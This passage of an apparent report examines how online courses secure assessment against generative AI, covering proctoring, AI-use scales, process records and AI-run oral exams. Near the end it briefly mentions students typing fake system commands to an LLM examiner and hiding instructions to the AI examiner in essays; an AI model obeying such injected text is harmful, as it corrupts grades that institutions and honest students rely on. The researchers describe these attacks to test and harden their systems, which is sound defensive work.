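ACCA's decision to give up remote exams reflects a judgement, not a measurement, but it deserves some weight. ACCA had years of recordings and misconduct cases to go on, and an organisation with half a million fee-paying students would not lightly make its qualification harder to take. It had also used invigilation all along, so its experience is evidence about proctored exams and not only about the unsupervised ones in Newton's survey.

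The Law School Admission Council in the United States announced a similar decision in late 2025, also because of security concerns. From August 2026, nearly all candidates would take its admission test, the LSAT, in person. Those with certain medical needs, or for whom travel would be an extreme hardship, could still apply to take it remotely.

Most of the people these decisions inconvenience are honest. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* collected complaints from British ACCA students, who said there was one exam centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall. One faced a 280-mile round trip. Another said that "a minority cheating have ruined it for the rest of us". Some planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall would suggest that remote cheating had raised the earlier rates, but travel and unfamiliar rooms could also lower them, so ACCA would need to compare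 candidates who had always used centres with those who had to switch.

Test centres have weaknesses too. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports on a case in New Zealand that an expert, who doubted that banning smart glasses would solve the problem, called "the tip of the iceberg". But an invigilator in the room can at least look at a candidate's glasses and ask the candidate to take them off or change seats, which a reviewer watching a recording the next day can't do.

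### Legal limits on watching candidates

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor students during tests as "high-risk" (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*). These systems are still legal, but the companies that make them must manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Universities that use them have duties too.

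Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that came into force in July, postponed them. For exam monitoring and the other high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Once they apply, a university should find it easier to learn from a vendor how often the software is wrong, and for whom.

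Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions in education, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Proctoring software may record that a candidate looked away from the screen, but software that inferred guilt or stress from the candidate's face would be illegal in an EU university.

The best-known US ruling concerns room scans, in which candidates show the room to the webcam before an exam. In August 2022, in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the public university had carried out an unreasonable search by having a chemistry student scan his bedroom. The judge accepted that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim but gave more weight to the privacy of the home, and noted that the university used the scans inconsistently and had other ways to protect its tests.

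The ruling has limited reach because the constitutional rule on searches binds public universities but not private ones, and one district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere. But the reasoning is useful to any institution because the court weighed the intrusion against the benefit. At Twente, reviewers found that the scans had little benefit because students moved the camera too fast or failed to show the desk.

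### Privacy, cost and fairness

Proctoring has a poor reputation with students. Marano et al. (2024) reviewed research on how students experience it and found that the main concerns were privacy, cost and whether it works. At Twente, students' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative before the experiment. The volunteers then found the software easy to set up, but technical problems forced some to restart the test several times, which would have been far more stressful in an exam that counted.

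Remote proctoring burdens some students more than others. A student with a quiet room, a good laptop and a fast connection may hardly notice the camera. Someone in a crowded house has to ask the family to keep out of view, and may worry that a child's voice will seem suspicious. Some students also can't easily afford a proctoring fee, even if the college announces it at enrolment.

Honest students also lose out if a university stops monitoring exams. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), based on research for the Office for Students, reports that some students were frustrated that their institutions did not seem able to tell human work from AI work. Others felt pressure to use AI because it looked like the most reliable route to a good grade.

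This fairness argument justifies supervision only as far as the supervision works. If proctoring deters half of the people who would otherwise cheat, honest students gain a good deal, which may justify some intrusion. If it deters very few and catches almost nobody, honest students put up with the camera and still end up with lower marks. How well it works probably depends on the exam. A webcam may deter someone tempted to check a formula, but it is less likely to deter someone who has spent weeks planning to cheat because a professional qualification is at stake.

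The case for remote proctoring is therefore strongest for exams with moderate stakes. Recording people in their bedrooms is out of proportion for a weekly quiz worth 2% of a grade, and ACCA has concluded that remote supervision isn't secure enough for a licence to practise. Final exams in ordinary online courses fall in between, and the realistic alternative for them is often no supervision at all. A college could let students choose between remote proctoring and a free place at a test centre or on campus, so that nobody has to be filmed at home. It could also keep the exam's share of the grade small enough that a few undetected cheats do limited damage.

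MOOC platforms have fewer options. A learner who has paid a small fee for a certificate will not travel 280 miles to earn it, so platforms such as Coursera have turned to their own proctoring tools. Employers have to decide how much webcam monitoring adds to the certificate's credibility.

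## How have designers changed work that learners do at home?

Colleges can monitor a two-hour exam by webcam, but not an essay written over two weeks or a weekly forum post. Most graded work in online courses is therefore still done at home, unsupervised, where learners can use any AI tool. Course designers have tried four approaches: they tell learners how much AI they may use, set tasks that they hope AI will do badly, ask for a record of how the work was done, or have learners use AI and grade their judgement of its output. Each approach can improve a course for people who want to learn, but there is little evidence that any of them stops other learners from having AI do the work.

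### Telling learners how much AI they may use

The best-known rules come from the 2023 AI Assessment Scale. The instructor gives each task one of five levels, and learners see the level before they start. Perkins, Roe and Furze rewrote the scale in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (2024), after schools and universities in more than a dozen countries had used it.

| Level | Original scale | Revised scale |
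|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | No AI, under supervision |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, but no AI text in the final version | AI for planning, in a task that grades the planning |
| 3 | AI for editing, with the learner's own text in an appendix | AI for drafting too, with the learner judging and revising the result |
| 4 | AI completes set parts and the learner evaluates them | AI throughout, with the learner directing it |
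| 5 | AI throughout, without saying which parts it wrote | New uses of AI that learners and teachers work out together |

In the revision, Perkins and colleagues dropped the appendix because nobody could verify that the learner had written the text in it. They also decided that level 1 makes sense only in a supervised setting, which they admitted is hard to arrange in online and distance courses. An asynchronous course without supervision can therefore use only levels 2 to 5, and its instructor can't tell which of them a learner kept to.

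The main study of the scale in use is *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024). It counted AI misconduct cases at British University Vietnam, a private campus university with about 2,500 students, before and after the university introduced the scale in October 2023.

| Semester starting | Submissions | AI misconduct cases | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
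| January 2023 | 1,722 | 112 | 6.50% |
| April 2023 | 5,255 | 86 | 1.64% |
| July 2023 | 1,576 | 4 | 0.25% |
| October 2023 | 3,996 | 0 | 0% |
| January 2024 | 4,159 | 4 | 0.10% |

Furze and colleagues saw this as a positive effect of the scale, but the rate had already fallen by 96% before the scale was introduced. The university also changed what it counted. Level 3 became the standard for take-home work, so AI editing was now allowed, and staff could lower a mark for misuse without reporting it. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say that crediting the scale alone "remains speculative".

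Average grades rose by 5.9% compared with a year earlier, and pass rates by 33.3%. Most of the students were working in a second language, and the researchers suggest that AI helped them express what they knew. That may be true, but AI would also raise marks on take-home work even if the students had learned nothing more.

### Can a rule work if nobody can check it?

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) object to the whole approach in *Talk is cheap*. They distinguish discursive changes to assessment, which are instructions students can ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Telling students not to use AI in a take-home essay is a discursive change, while having them write the essay in a supervised room is a structural one.

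Many universities label assignments red, amber or green to show how much AI use they allow, but instructors have no equivalent of traffic police or cameras to enforce a red label. Corbin and colleagues say the labels create an "enforcement illusion", because staff come to believe they have secured a task when they have only stated its rules. An economist's blog post, *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), reproduces a passage in which they argue that changing only the instructions, and not the task, probably does more harm than good to validity. If only half the class obeys a rule, students' marks also depend partly on whether they followed it.

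Furze accepts much of this, writing in *How (not) to use the AIAS* (2025) that many students will keep to a limit but a sizeable number won't, and that "a colourful piece of paper and a hopeful expectation" do not make an assessment secure. Teachers are meant to use the scale to design assessments, by choosing a level and then rewriting the instructions, the evidence that students must supply and the marking guide to fit it. In one example of level 2, film students plan a documentary with AI's help, and the storyboard counts for 25% of the grade. The teacher can judge how well the storyboard works as a plan whether or not AI helped to draw it.

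Both sides therefore agree that a stated rule cannot secure a grade, but they disagree about whether five levels are more useful than a choice between supervised work and work with no limits on AI use. Perkins and colleagues think that teachers and students need the extra detail while AI is still new to them, which is a reasonable argument for guidance. In the British student poll, some of those who put AI text into their work probably did not think they were cheating, and a clear level would have helped them understand what was allowed. But if an instructor can't distinguish level 2 work from level 4 work, the level isn't a reliable guide to what a mark means.

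Structural changes to assessment also take time. Carrigan (2026), who has some sympathy with Corbin and colleagues, worries that trust in credentials could collapse before poorly funded universities can redesign their assessments. On that view, universities need clear rules in the meantime, as long as the rules don't become an excuse to delay the redesign.

Some instructors also ask students to declare how they used AI. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) proposes a different declaration form for each type of task, to accompany a scale that sets limits on AI use. A form with specific questions should produce clearer answers than a general request to "acknowledge any AI use". But Perkins and colleagues cite research showing that students hesitate to declare AI use even when the course permits it. Students who have broken the rules also have a strong reason to leave the form blank.

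### Tasks meant to be hard for AI

When ChatGPT was new, a common suggestion was to set "authentic" assignments, which resemble problems from working life. Supporters expected them to be harder to fake than standard essays, and British sector bodies encouraged universities to adopt them.

Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, tested the idea at two British business schools. They chose six assignments, ranging from case studies of business problems to conventional literature reviews. For each assignment, they took three pieces of real student work, made a second version of each piece with passages by ChatGPT 3.5, and spent up to 90 minutes producing one more piece entirely with ChatGPT. Four pairs of markers graded 21 pieces each and then guessed which ones involved AI.

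The pairs guessed correctly on between 7 and 18 of the 21 pieces. Since 12 contained AI text, a pair that answered "AI" every time would have got 12 right. The best pair included a lecturer who ran two of the courses and taught groups of about 20, an advantage that MOOC markers do not have. The authenticity of the assignment made no difference to whether markers could spot AI.

Six assignments are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and none of them took place in a real workplace. The researchers also measured whether markers noticed AI use, not how well the AI did the work. However, they used an LLM that was already old when the study came out, and case studies seem unlikely to protect a course any better against the LLMs of 2026.

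Asking about very recent events used to offer some protection against chatbot use. The first version of ChatGPT was trained on text that ended in September 2021, so it had no information about, for example, last month's election. But chatbots can now search the web, and learners can also attach the article they were asked about.

Local data has a similar weakness, because a learner given a spreadsheet of rainfall in their town can pass it on to an LLM. Asking learners to collect the data themselves gives more protection if the instructor can check it. For example, three learners could count cars at the same road junction on the same morning, and the instructor could compare their figures. Similar figures would be decent evidence that the learners went, but would not show who wrote the analysis.

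AI agents can now answer reflective prompts too, according to WCET (2026), which concludes that much of what colleges have traditionally accepted as proof of learning no longer provides it. Reflection may also require honest learners to tell a stranger about their family, health or work to get the marks.

These tasks can still be worth setting. A nurse who applies a theory to her own ward may learn more than she would from a textbook case. But designers should choose these tasks for what they teach, because there is no good evidence that they stop learners from using AI.

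### Records of how the work came about

A third approach is to grade, or at least collect, evidence of how students did the work. Değerli (2026), in *Revisiting Software Engineering Education in the Era of Large Language Models*, suggests asking whether students can explain and justify their work instead of whether they produced it alone. The evidence would include students' AI prompts, version histories, reflective reports and spoken defences of their designs. Değerli has not yet tested this theoretical proposal, but the paper includes a plan to compare ordinary and process-based versions of courses at several Turkish universities.

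Each kind of record can mislead in both directions.

| Evidence | What it records | How a learner could fake it | Why an honest learner might look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The text on a few set dates | Ask an LLM for a rough draft, then a better one | They write everything in one sitting |
| Version history | Successive saved versions, with times | Retype AI text slowly, or have an AI agent type it | They write on paper or in another program and paste in the result |
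| Writing log | Keystrokes, pauses, deletions and pasted text | Retype AI text, with a few pauses and corrections | They dictate because of a disability |
| Annotated AI transcript | Requests, replies and the learner's notes on what they kept | Leave out the chat that wrote the essay | They asked one question on a phone and did not save the chat |

Perkins and colleagues warn that determined students can get around document tracking. They add that demanding proof of authorship may favour students who can pay for better AI tools or know how to hide their use. AI agents have since made a document's history easier to fake, because an agent that can type into a quiz can also type into a document over several evenings.

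Reading drafts and version histories takes time. If 100 learners each submit three drafts and an instructor spends ten minutes on each draft, one assignment takes 50 hours. In a MOOC with 5,000 learners, a two-minute look at each version history would take about 167 hours. Software could pick out the records that look odd, but it would need the same checks for false alarms as an AI detector.

Writing logs also intrude on learners' privacy. Unlike an essay, a full log shows what time someone works, how long they hesitate, and which sentences they deleted, perhaps because they decided against sharing them with the instructor. Instructors can limit the intrusion by asking for a version history instead of a keystroke log, letting learners keep the file, and opening it only if a question arises.

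Used that way, the records help honest learners most. A student wrongly flagged by a detector can show three weeks of drafts. A convincing history is evidence of honest work but not proof, and a missing one should count for little against a student unless the course asked for a history at the start.

Corbin and colleagues propose a more secure approach, authenticated checkpoints, in which learners discuss their developing ideas live before they hand in the final essay, so the instructor hears their reasoning at least once. The researchers also suggest linking assignments so that each builds on the last. Linking alone won't prevent AI use, since a learner can give an LLM all the earlier assignments. The approach's security therefore depends largely on the live discussions, which many asynchronous courses don't have.

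### Grading a learner's critique of AI

The fourth approach is to assume that learners will use AI and to grade what they do with it. This suits weekly discussion posts because AI agents can already write and submit them, as a business professor noted with some alarm in AI Exchange @ UVA's *It's 10 PM and an AI Just Did My Students' Homework* (2026).

Suppose an asynchronous course in public health asks learners whether a city should tax sugary drinks. They write 200 words and reply to two classmates. In the redesigned version, the instructor generates an AI answer to the question and posts it for everyone, so that nobody needs a paid chatbot. It includes this claim: "After a similar city introduced the tax, sales of sugary drinks there fell by 40%, so residents consumed 40% less sugar." Learners then have three things to do, for ten marks:

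- identify the most serious mistake in the answer and explain it with a figure from the week's reading (4 marks);
- correct the claim (3 marks);
- reply to a classmate who chose a different mistake, and argue which one matters more (3 marks).

Suppose that, according to the reading, sugary drinks supply a quarter of the sugar people consume. A 40% fall in drink sales would then reduce total sugar by only 10% (0.25 × 40%). If residents bought half of the missing drinks in the next town, the reduction would be 5%. Learners could then disagree about whether the arithmetic error or the failure to consider shopping elsewhere is the worse mistake. A post saying only that AI "can be biased" would earn no marks, because it could be said of any AI answer.

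The new task gives learners practice in checking a confidently stated claim against a source, which is useful well beyond the course, and no one gains an unfair advantage by breaking a ban on AI. The instructor also reads posts about a specific problem instead of 60 similar opinions.

But a critique of the AI answer doesn't show that the learner did the thinking. Anyone can paste the answer, the reading and the marking guide into another chatbot and ask for a critique, and current LLMs would very probably find both mistakes. Even an honest post shows only that the learner can find a mistake after the instructor has said there is one, not whether they would have noticed it unprompted or could have built an argument of their own.

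The task probably works better as practice worth a small share of the grade, with a different flawed answer in a supervised test. The instructor could instead try the task on several chatbots first and reserve most of the marks for points the chatbots miss. However, this would mainly hurt honest beginners, who tend to find the obvious mistakes, and the instructor would have to redo it with each new LLM.

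Not everyone thinks courses should require AI. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026) disagree among themselves in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*. Khan thinks teachers must prepare students for a world in which AI is everywhere, while Bertram Gallant would prefer narrower tools that assist students without doing the work for them. A critic of the Australian reforms goes further in *The off ramp* and calls teaching AI skills through unsupervised assessments "terrible pedagogy". The discussion task avoids part of this dispute because learners evaluate AI text without having to generate any.

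### What two online-course teams advise

In *GenAI and Academic Integrity in Online Courses*, Gaspar and Daniels (2026) advise instructors at the University of Michigan. They suggest a design change for each reason students cheat.

- Students who feel that nobody notices them need an instructor who is visibly present, through short weekly videos, for example, and activities in which they respond to one another's thinking.
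- Students who don't know where the line is need plain rules with examples. Asking AI to reword a paragraph might be acceptable, while submitting a discussion post that it wrote is not.
- Students who see an assignment as busywork need to know its purpose, and should be able to apply it to their own lives or surroundings.
- Students who are short of time need large projects in smaller pieces, with feedback on drafts.

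Gaspar and Daniels say that a fully "cheat-proof" course is unrealistic, and they don't claim that their suggestions will eliminate misconduct. They offer no data on whether students in courses built this way hand over less work to AI. Their account of students' motives, which includes lack of time, is plausible, since students who tried to buy essays also often mentioned it. But their suggestion to open modules one at a time on fixed dates may add to the time pressure on some students. It helps people who put things off but hinders a parent who had planned to do three weeks' work in one quiet week.

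Oregon State Ecampus tells instructors to first run each assignment through an AI tool to see how well it does. Where the tool succeeds, they should collect evidence of learning in another way. In its main example, small groups discuss a case by video and record the conversation instead of posting on a forum. Each student then makes a short video about what they thought at first, how their view changed and what they still need to learn.

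A live conversation is much harder to hand over to AI than a forum post. It also requires four or five students to be free at the same time, and many of them chose an asynchronous course to avoid that. The individual video gives weaker evidence because a student can read from a script. Like the Michigan team, Ecampus reports no outcome data.

Ecampus also says that instructors should not assume students will use AI just because it is available, citing its own survey from autumn 2023, which is now a poor guide to what students do. A separate post on Oregon State University's course-design blog suggests that instructors write a course's AI rules with their students, first surveying them or discussing news stories with them, then drafting a policy and showing it to them. Students may well understand the resulting rules better, but the rules are no easier to enforce.

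For *The wicked problem of AI and assessment*, Corbin, Bearman and colleagues interviewed 20 teachers who design assessments and came to doubt that the problem AI poses has a single right solution. Designers who accept this can stop looking for an assignment that AI cannot do and instead decide how much weight to give any unsupervised assignment.

### Secure and open assessment at Sydney

The "two-lane approach" that Liu and Bridgeman proposed in 2023 is now official policy across the University of Sydney, according to *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*. Secure assessments are supervised and establish what students can do. In open assessments, students may use AI, and teachers help them use it well. Liu and Bridgeman see no "viable middle ground" between the two, because teachers cannot control how much AI students use in unsupervised work.

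Other Australian universities have adopted the same division. Curtin University lets staff restrict AI in live, supervised tasks and calls banning it anywhere else "inadvisable".

*The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025) argues that teachers should not permit unlimited AI use just because they can't always detect it. Universities sometimes fail to detect bought essays too, yet nobody would suggest allowing them in half of all assessments. The paper argues that courses need a middle lane in which students may use AI within limits.

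The comparison with essay mills shows that a rule can be worth having even if people sometimes get away with breaking it. But buying an essay costs money and has no legitimate educational use, and few students admit to it. Almost all students in the British poll had used AI for assessed work in some way, often helpfully, and the same program can explain a concept or write the essay. A limit on AI use is much easier to break than a ban on essay mills. A middle lane may well teach good habits, but its marks would be no better evidence of learning than marks from an open assessment.

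Dividing assessment into open and secure parts does little good if students can still pass the course mainly on open work, as they can with near-perfect marks on homework that counts for half the grade. The usual remedy is a hurdle, a rule that students must pass the secure part to pass the course.

### What Australia's regulator expects

Hurdles are also part of the guidance that Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), commissioned from assessment specialists. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) start from a legal standard that requires universities to show that students have achieved the specified learning outcomes. They say that because detecting AI with certainty is "all but impossible", a university can allow AI, set tasks in which AI doesn't change what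 the student has to demonstrate, or supervise students. They add that allowing any AI in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task. Dawson and Liu worked on both this guidance and *Talk is cheap*, so the two are not independent support for each other.

The guidance describes three ways to organise secure assessment:

- Across a whole degree, students take a limited number of secure assessments at important points. This needs fewer supervised tasks but a lot of coordination between teachers, and it suits professional degrees better than flexible ones.
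- In every subject, students must pass at least one secure task. Universities can introduce this quickly, but each teacher then has to run a task that is really secure.
- In a mixed system, some subjects share secure assessments and others have their own.

The whole-degree approach looks the most practical for online students who live far from campus, since it could mean one or two supervised visits a year instead of one for every subject. It can't help someone taking a single MOOC that isn't part of a degree. Lodge and colleagues say that securing each subject separately suits short credentials, but that puts the full cost of supervision on one course.

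They offer no outcome data comparing the three approaches and don't intend the guidance to be prescriptive. They also warn universities against simply returning to timed exams, which are familiar and secure but can narrow what students learn and worsen existing inequalities.

Their strongest caution about online study is that universities should rigorously examine whether any task students submit asynchronously can still show learning, and should think carefully about degrees that depend on such tasks. In *From Compass to Map*, Lodge again calls fully online and asynchronous assessment a weak point, and says that TEQSA would move to a regulatory approach to these risks in 2026. TEQSA's *TAFE Talks* (2025), a presentation to vocational colleges, had already said that the agency would increasingly consider how well providers manage AI risks when it registers them and accredits their courses.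 An online provider would then have to satisfy the regulator without a route designed for courses that never bring students together.

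## How can an online course confirm what a learner knows?

A grade is secure only if the institution knows, at some point, who is answering and with what help. An online course can check this through a live video conversation, an interview run by an LLM, or an exam at a test centre or partner campus. A degree programme can also run these checks a few times over several years instead of once per course. In general, the harder a method is to cheat, the more it costs the college or burdens the learner.

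### A conversation by video

An oral check is like a short viva voce, the spoken examination that doctoral candidates take on their theses. Some programmes at the University of Waikato in New Zealand turned to oral assessment after nearly 200 incidents of AI misuse since 2023, according to AcademicJobs' *Massey's Bold Move Back to Traditional Exams*. In the University of London project *Managing Academic Integrity in Online assessment*, Hatzipanagos, Tait and colleagues name vivas as one way to verify students' work.

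In a ten-minute check, the examiner might compare the learner's face with an identity document and then ask three questions. The first is about a choice in the submitted work, such as why the learner trusted one set of sales figures over another. The second is about what would follow if a condition changed. The third is about another part of the course and is drawn at random from a question bank, so that learners who have taken the check can't tell others what to expect.

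Questions about a submission mostly test whether the learner wrote it, while questions about the course test what the learner knows, which matters more for the grade. Where a course allows AI, a learner who had help but can explain and extend every step has earned the mark. The questions should come within days of submission, because someone who wrote every word may stumble over the details two months later, as a student did in one complaint that the English ombudsman upheld.

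Examiners also need a rule for how much help they may give. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, give full credit only for what a student volunteers after a general prompt. For example, a student who is asked how the Turing test works and describes a questioner, a human and a machine communicating by text gets full credit for that point. A student who names the participants only when the examiner asks "who participates in the test?" gets partial credit.

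Staff time is the main obstacle to oral exams. At ten minutes each, examining 300 learners takes 50 hours, and examining 20,000 takes about 3,300 hours, roughly two people's full-time work for a year. Exams may also take longer than ten minutes. Challen and Zilles cite a course where examining 40 students took 20 hours, and at that pace 300 would take 150 hours. Courses with hundreds of students have managed oral exams by training teams of teaching assistants and marking only pass or fail. A MOOC with 20,000 learners could examine a random sample, but even one learner in 50 would mean 400 exams, and a 2% chance of being questioned is unlikely to deter cheating.

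Examiners also differ in how strictly they mark. In a clinical examination for British doctors, those differences alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25, according to research that Challen and Zilles cite. At that rate, the choice of examiner would change the result for 12 of 300 learners. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) cites reviews which found that shared marking guides and criteria fixed in advance reduce the problem. But an examiner who sticks closely to a script can't follow up on an odd answer, and following up is much of the reason for having a conversation.

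### The "viva voce simulator"

An LLM could conduct the conversation instead. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a simple version, a web page that passes a set of written instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. The LLM receives the student's submitted work.
2. It asks one open question about a specific, non-trivial detail in it.
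3. It judges the typed reply for depth, coherence and accuracy, then asks a follow-up or moves to another part of the work. It asks four or five questions in all, mostly "why" and "how".
4. It writes a paragraph assessing the student and gives a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student is the author.
5. A human examiner receives the transcript and makes the final judgement.

The published test was a single conversation. Drake answered five questions about an essay on Jesus's attitude to the forgiveness of debts, which he had written as a final-year Oxford undergraduate in 2012, and scored 95. Church and colleagues thought the simulator praised the answers too often, and noticed that it referred to a page number although it had only plain text. Drake had published a version of the essay in 2014, and Gemini had probably seen it in training, but the simulator didn't mistake the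 essay for plagiarism.

This shows that an LLM can ask sensible questions about a specialised essay, but not that the simulator can tell an author from an impostor, because no impostor took the test. If a student who spends an evening studying an AI-written essay also scores 90, the score is useless as evidence of authorship. A score of 95 also doesn't mean a 95% probability that the student wrote the essay, since nobody has checked how often people with that score wrote the work. A better test would have a few dozen students each defend one essay of their own and one written by an LLM, with time to prepare for both.

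### AI examiners with real students

At New York University's business school, Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a speaking AI examiner for the final exam of an undergraduate course on AI products, with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took the exam from home at any time during a nine-day period. The examiner asked about each student's own project and then about a business case from the course. Three LLMs, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, marked the transcript separately on five criteria, read one another's marks and reasons, and revised their own marks. One of them then combined the results into a mark out of 20.

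The first 36 AI-run oral exams cost $15 in total, or 42 cents each, according to The Decoder. A monthly subscription covered all the speaking time. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that time beyond the subscription's allowance would cost about 11 cents a minute, including marking. At that rate, a ten-minute check of 20,000 learners would cost about $22,000, compared with about $83,000 for human examiners paid $25 an hour. Writing a new exam and marking guide took four to eight hours.

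The early version of the AI examiner made mistakes that a human examiner would probably have avoided. In autumn, 31% of its question turns contained several questions, and it treated pauses for thought as dropped calls. When told to choose a case at random from eight, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have told later ones what to prepare. The researchers fixed this by moving the random choice into ordinary program code, and they reduced the share of turns with several questions to 11%. After one student asked them to "make it less mean", they also replaced the examiner's voice, which had been cloned from a professor's keynote speech.

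| Students' answers in voluntary surveys | Autumn 2025 (30 replies) | Spring 2026 (32 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| The exam tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| The examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
| More stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer a human oral examiner | 27% | 19% |
| Would prefer an AI oral examiner | 13% | 25% |

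The three LLMs agreed poorly until they had read one another's marks. In autumn, Gemini averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude 13.0. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 in autumn and 0.65 in spring, below the usual standard of 0.80. After the LLMs conferred, it rose to 0.86 and 0.90. These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the LLMs may simply have moved toward one another's marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think evidence from the transcripts persuaded the LLMs, but they can't rule out simple conformity.

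In an informal comparison, the instructor and a teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most generous LLM, but he accepted most of the stricter LLM marks after reading the evidence for them. That could mean the LLMs were right, or that a detailed written case for a lower mark is persuasive. Under the current rules, a person reviews an exam when the LLMs still disagree, which happened with one of the 37 in spring. At the same rate, a MOOC with 20,000 learners would have about 540 exams to review. No one would notice mistakes that all three LLMs made together.

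Challen and Zilles made a more direct comparison at the University of Illinois, on a smaller scale and with typed conversations. One LLM talks to the student, while a second, hidden LLM holds the marking guide and tells the first what to ask next. The first can't leak the answers because it doesn't have them. Before using the system, the researchers tested it with other LLMs playing students of different abilities, including cheats who demanded the answers or typed fake system commands. They examined these simulated students on an invented scientific method, because an LLM told to play someone who doesn't know about the Turing test still has information about it. All 11 simulated students received the intended marks.

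The system then graded real students too generously. Eleven people in an AI literacy course made 41 attempts, which did not count towards their grades, at a median cost of 27 cents. When a different LLM later marked the transcripts, it gave the same grade as the live system only 35% of the time. It gave the top grade to 2 attempts, compared with the live system's 20. The live system had credited students with points that its own questions had supplied. The two researchers also marked ten transcripts without seeing the LLMs' grades. They agreed with each other on six, and the two LLMs that re-marked the same transcripts agreed on seven.

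The lesson also applies at NYU where, according to Fortune (2026), the examiner gives clues to students who struggle. Whoever marks the transcript has to distinguish what the student already knew from what the clue revealed. Challen and Zilles now plan to have an LLM mark the whole conversation afterwards, and to call in the instructor if its mark differs from the live one.

AI oral exams are spreading before anyone has established whether they grade accurately. The NYU tool is open to instructors anywhere, and NYU Stern reports that more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities have used it. The instructor sets the final grade, but this guards against grading errors only if the instructor reads the transcripts.

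### Nerves, language and disability

Oral exams make many students anxious, but experience may help. Challen and Zilles cite research on courses with hundreds of students in which teaching assistants gave oral exams. Stress fell after the first exam, and students across demographic groups reported good experiences. But at NYU, all nine survey respondents who had taken an oral exam before found the AI oral exam more stressful than a written one. Nine people are too few to be conclusive, though unfamiliarity with oral exams doesn't seem to fully explain the stress.

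Second-language speakers can struggle to find the right words under pressure. Before the exam, some NYU students worried that the AI examiner would misunderstand their accents. Afterwards, one international student said the hard part had been "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". A live transcript, added in spring, lets students correct misheard words but doesn't give them more time to answer. Learners who stutter or process speech slowly have the same problem with both human and AI examiners. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations, though, found the AI examiner less stressful than a typical exam.

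Ipeirotis and Rizakos want adjustable time limits, an ungraded practice run and a typed alternative before colleges use such exams more widely. These seem like minimum requirements for human oral checks too. The researchers have not tested whether scores are equally accurate for different groups of students, and 73 students would hardly be enough to do so. A MOOC with learners in a hundred countries should not make an oral check compulsory until someone has tested this.

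### Prompting and impersonation

Follow-up questions work well against a memorised script because they depend on what the learner has just said. They work much less well against live help, since a learner can have a second LLM listen to the question and show an answer on another screen or play it through an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that nobody can fully prevent this, and that a fluent student who repeats such answers naturally would leave no trace in the transcript or video.

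NYU's students record themselves by webcam, which discourages a friend from sitting beside them but helps only if someone watches the recording. In spring, a personal link identified each student. Like a password, a link can be given to someone else, though the recording would show that person's face.

A human examiner on a video call can compare the learner's face with an identity document and with recordings of earlier checks, ask to see the learner's screen, and notice if every answer comes after the same short delay. An impostor who took the whole course under someone else's name would still have to pass the document check. But the examiner can't see an earpiece under long hair, and nobody seems to have measured how often examiners notice live AI help. Staged cheating, the method used to test Proctorio at Twente, would be a good way to measure this.

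The developers of the typed systems concluded that an exam that counts should be supervised. Church and colleagues recommend a supervised room with secure computers, because otherwise a student can paste each question into another chatbot. They also warn that students might hide instructions to the AI examiner in their essays. In May 2026, Challen and Zilles ran a trial exam on locked-down university computers with an invigilator. This setup gives the strongest evidence of any AI-run format, but it requires the travel that online learners hoped to avoid. An oral check at home is still much better evidence than an unsupervised essay, because cheating takes more effort and has to continue throughout the conversation.

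### Exams in person for online students

Massey University in New Zealand has gone back to in-person exams, although distance learners made up 47.7% of its students in 2024, according to Surf Wiki. After 2020 it relied heavily on home exams supervised online. In June 2024, about 400 students couldn't log on or were delayed, and the university replaced the supervised exams for the next semester with alternatives such as open-book online tests (RNZ, 2024). These were easier to run but made cheating much easier.

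Massey University (2026) lists the papers behind its return to secured assessment in its reply to a request for official information. Its leaders considered the change in autumn 2025, and an interim secure exam plan for 2026–27 followed in January. The requester asked specifically about the effects on distance and disabled students. None of the listed titles mentions disabled students, although the papers may discuss them. Students can apply for alternative exam arrangements by 11 May for the first semester of 2026, with some flexibility for later emergencies, according to Massey University's *Extra assistance and alternative arrangements for exams*.

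Open Polytechnic, which teaches by distance across New Zealand, also sets in-person exams in some courses. It offers venues around the country, but according to its *Exam dates and venue information*, dates and times are not flexible. Students who started in March 2026 had their exams in one week in June.

Others, including the California Virtual Campus, objected to in-person proctoring because of its effect on working adults and disabled students. A company working for five Australian universities argues in Future Campus' *New Assessment Framework measures learning* (2026) that students need not be physically present if a course is designed to produce observable evidence of what they can do. The principle is reasonable, but the company has a commercial interest in it, and observing students remotely is difficult.

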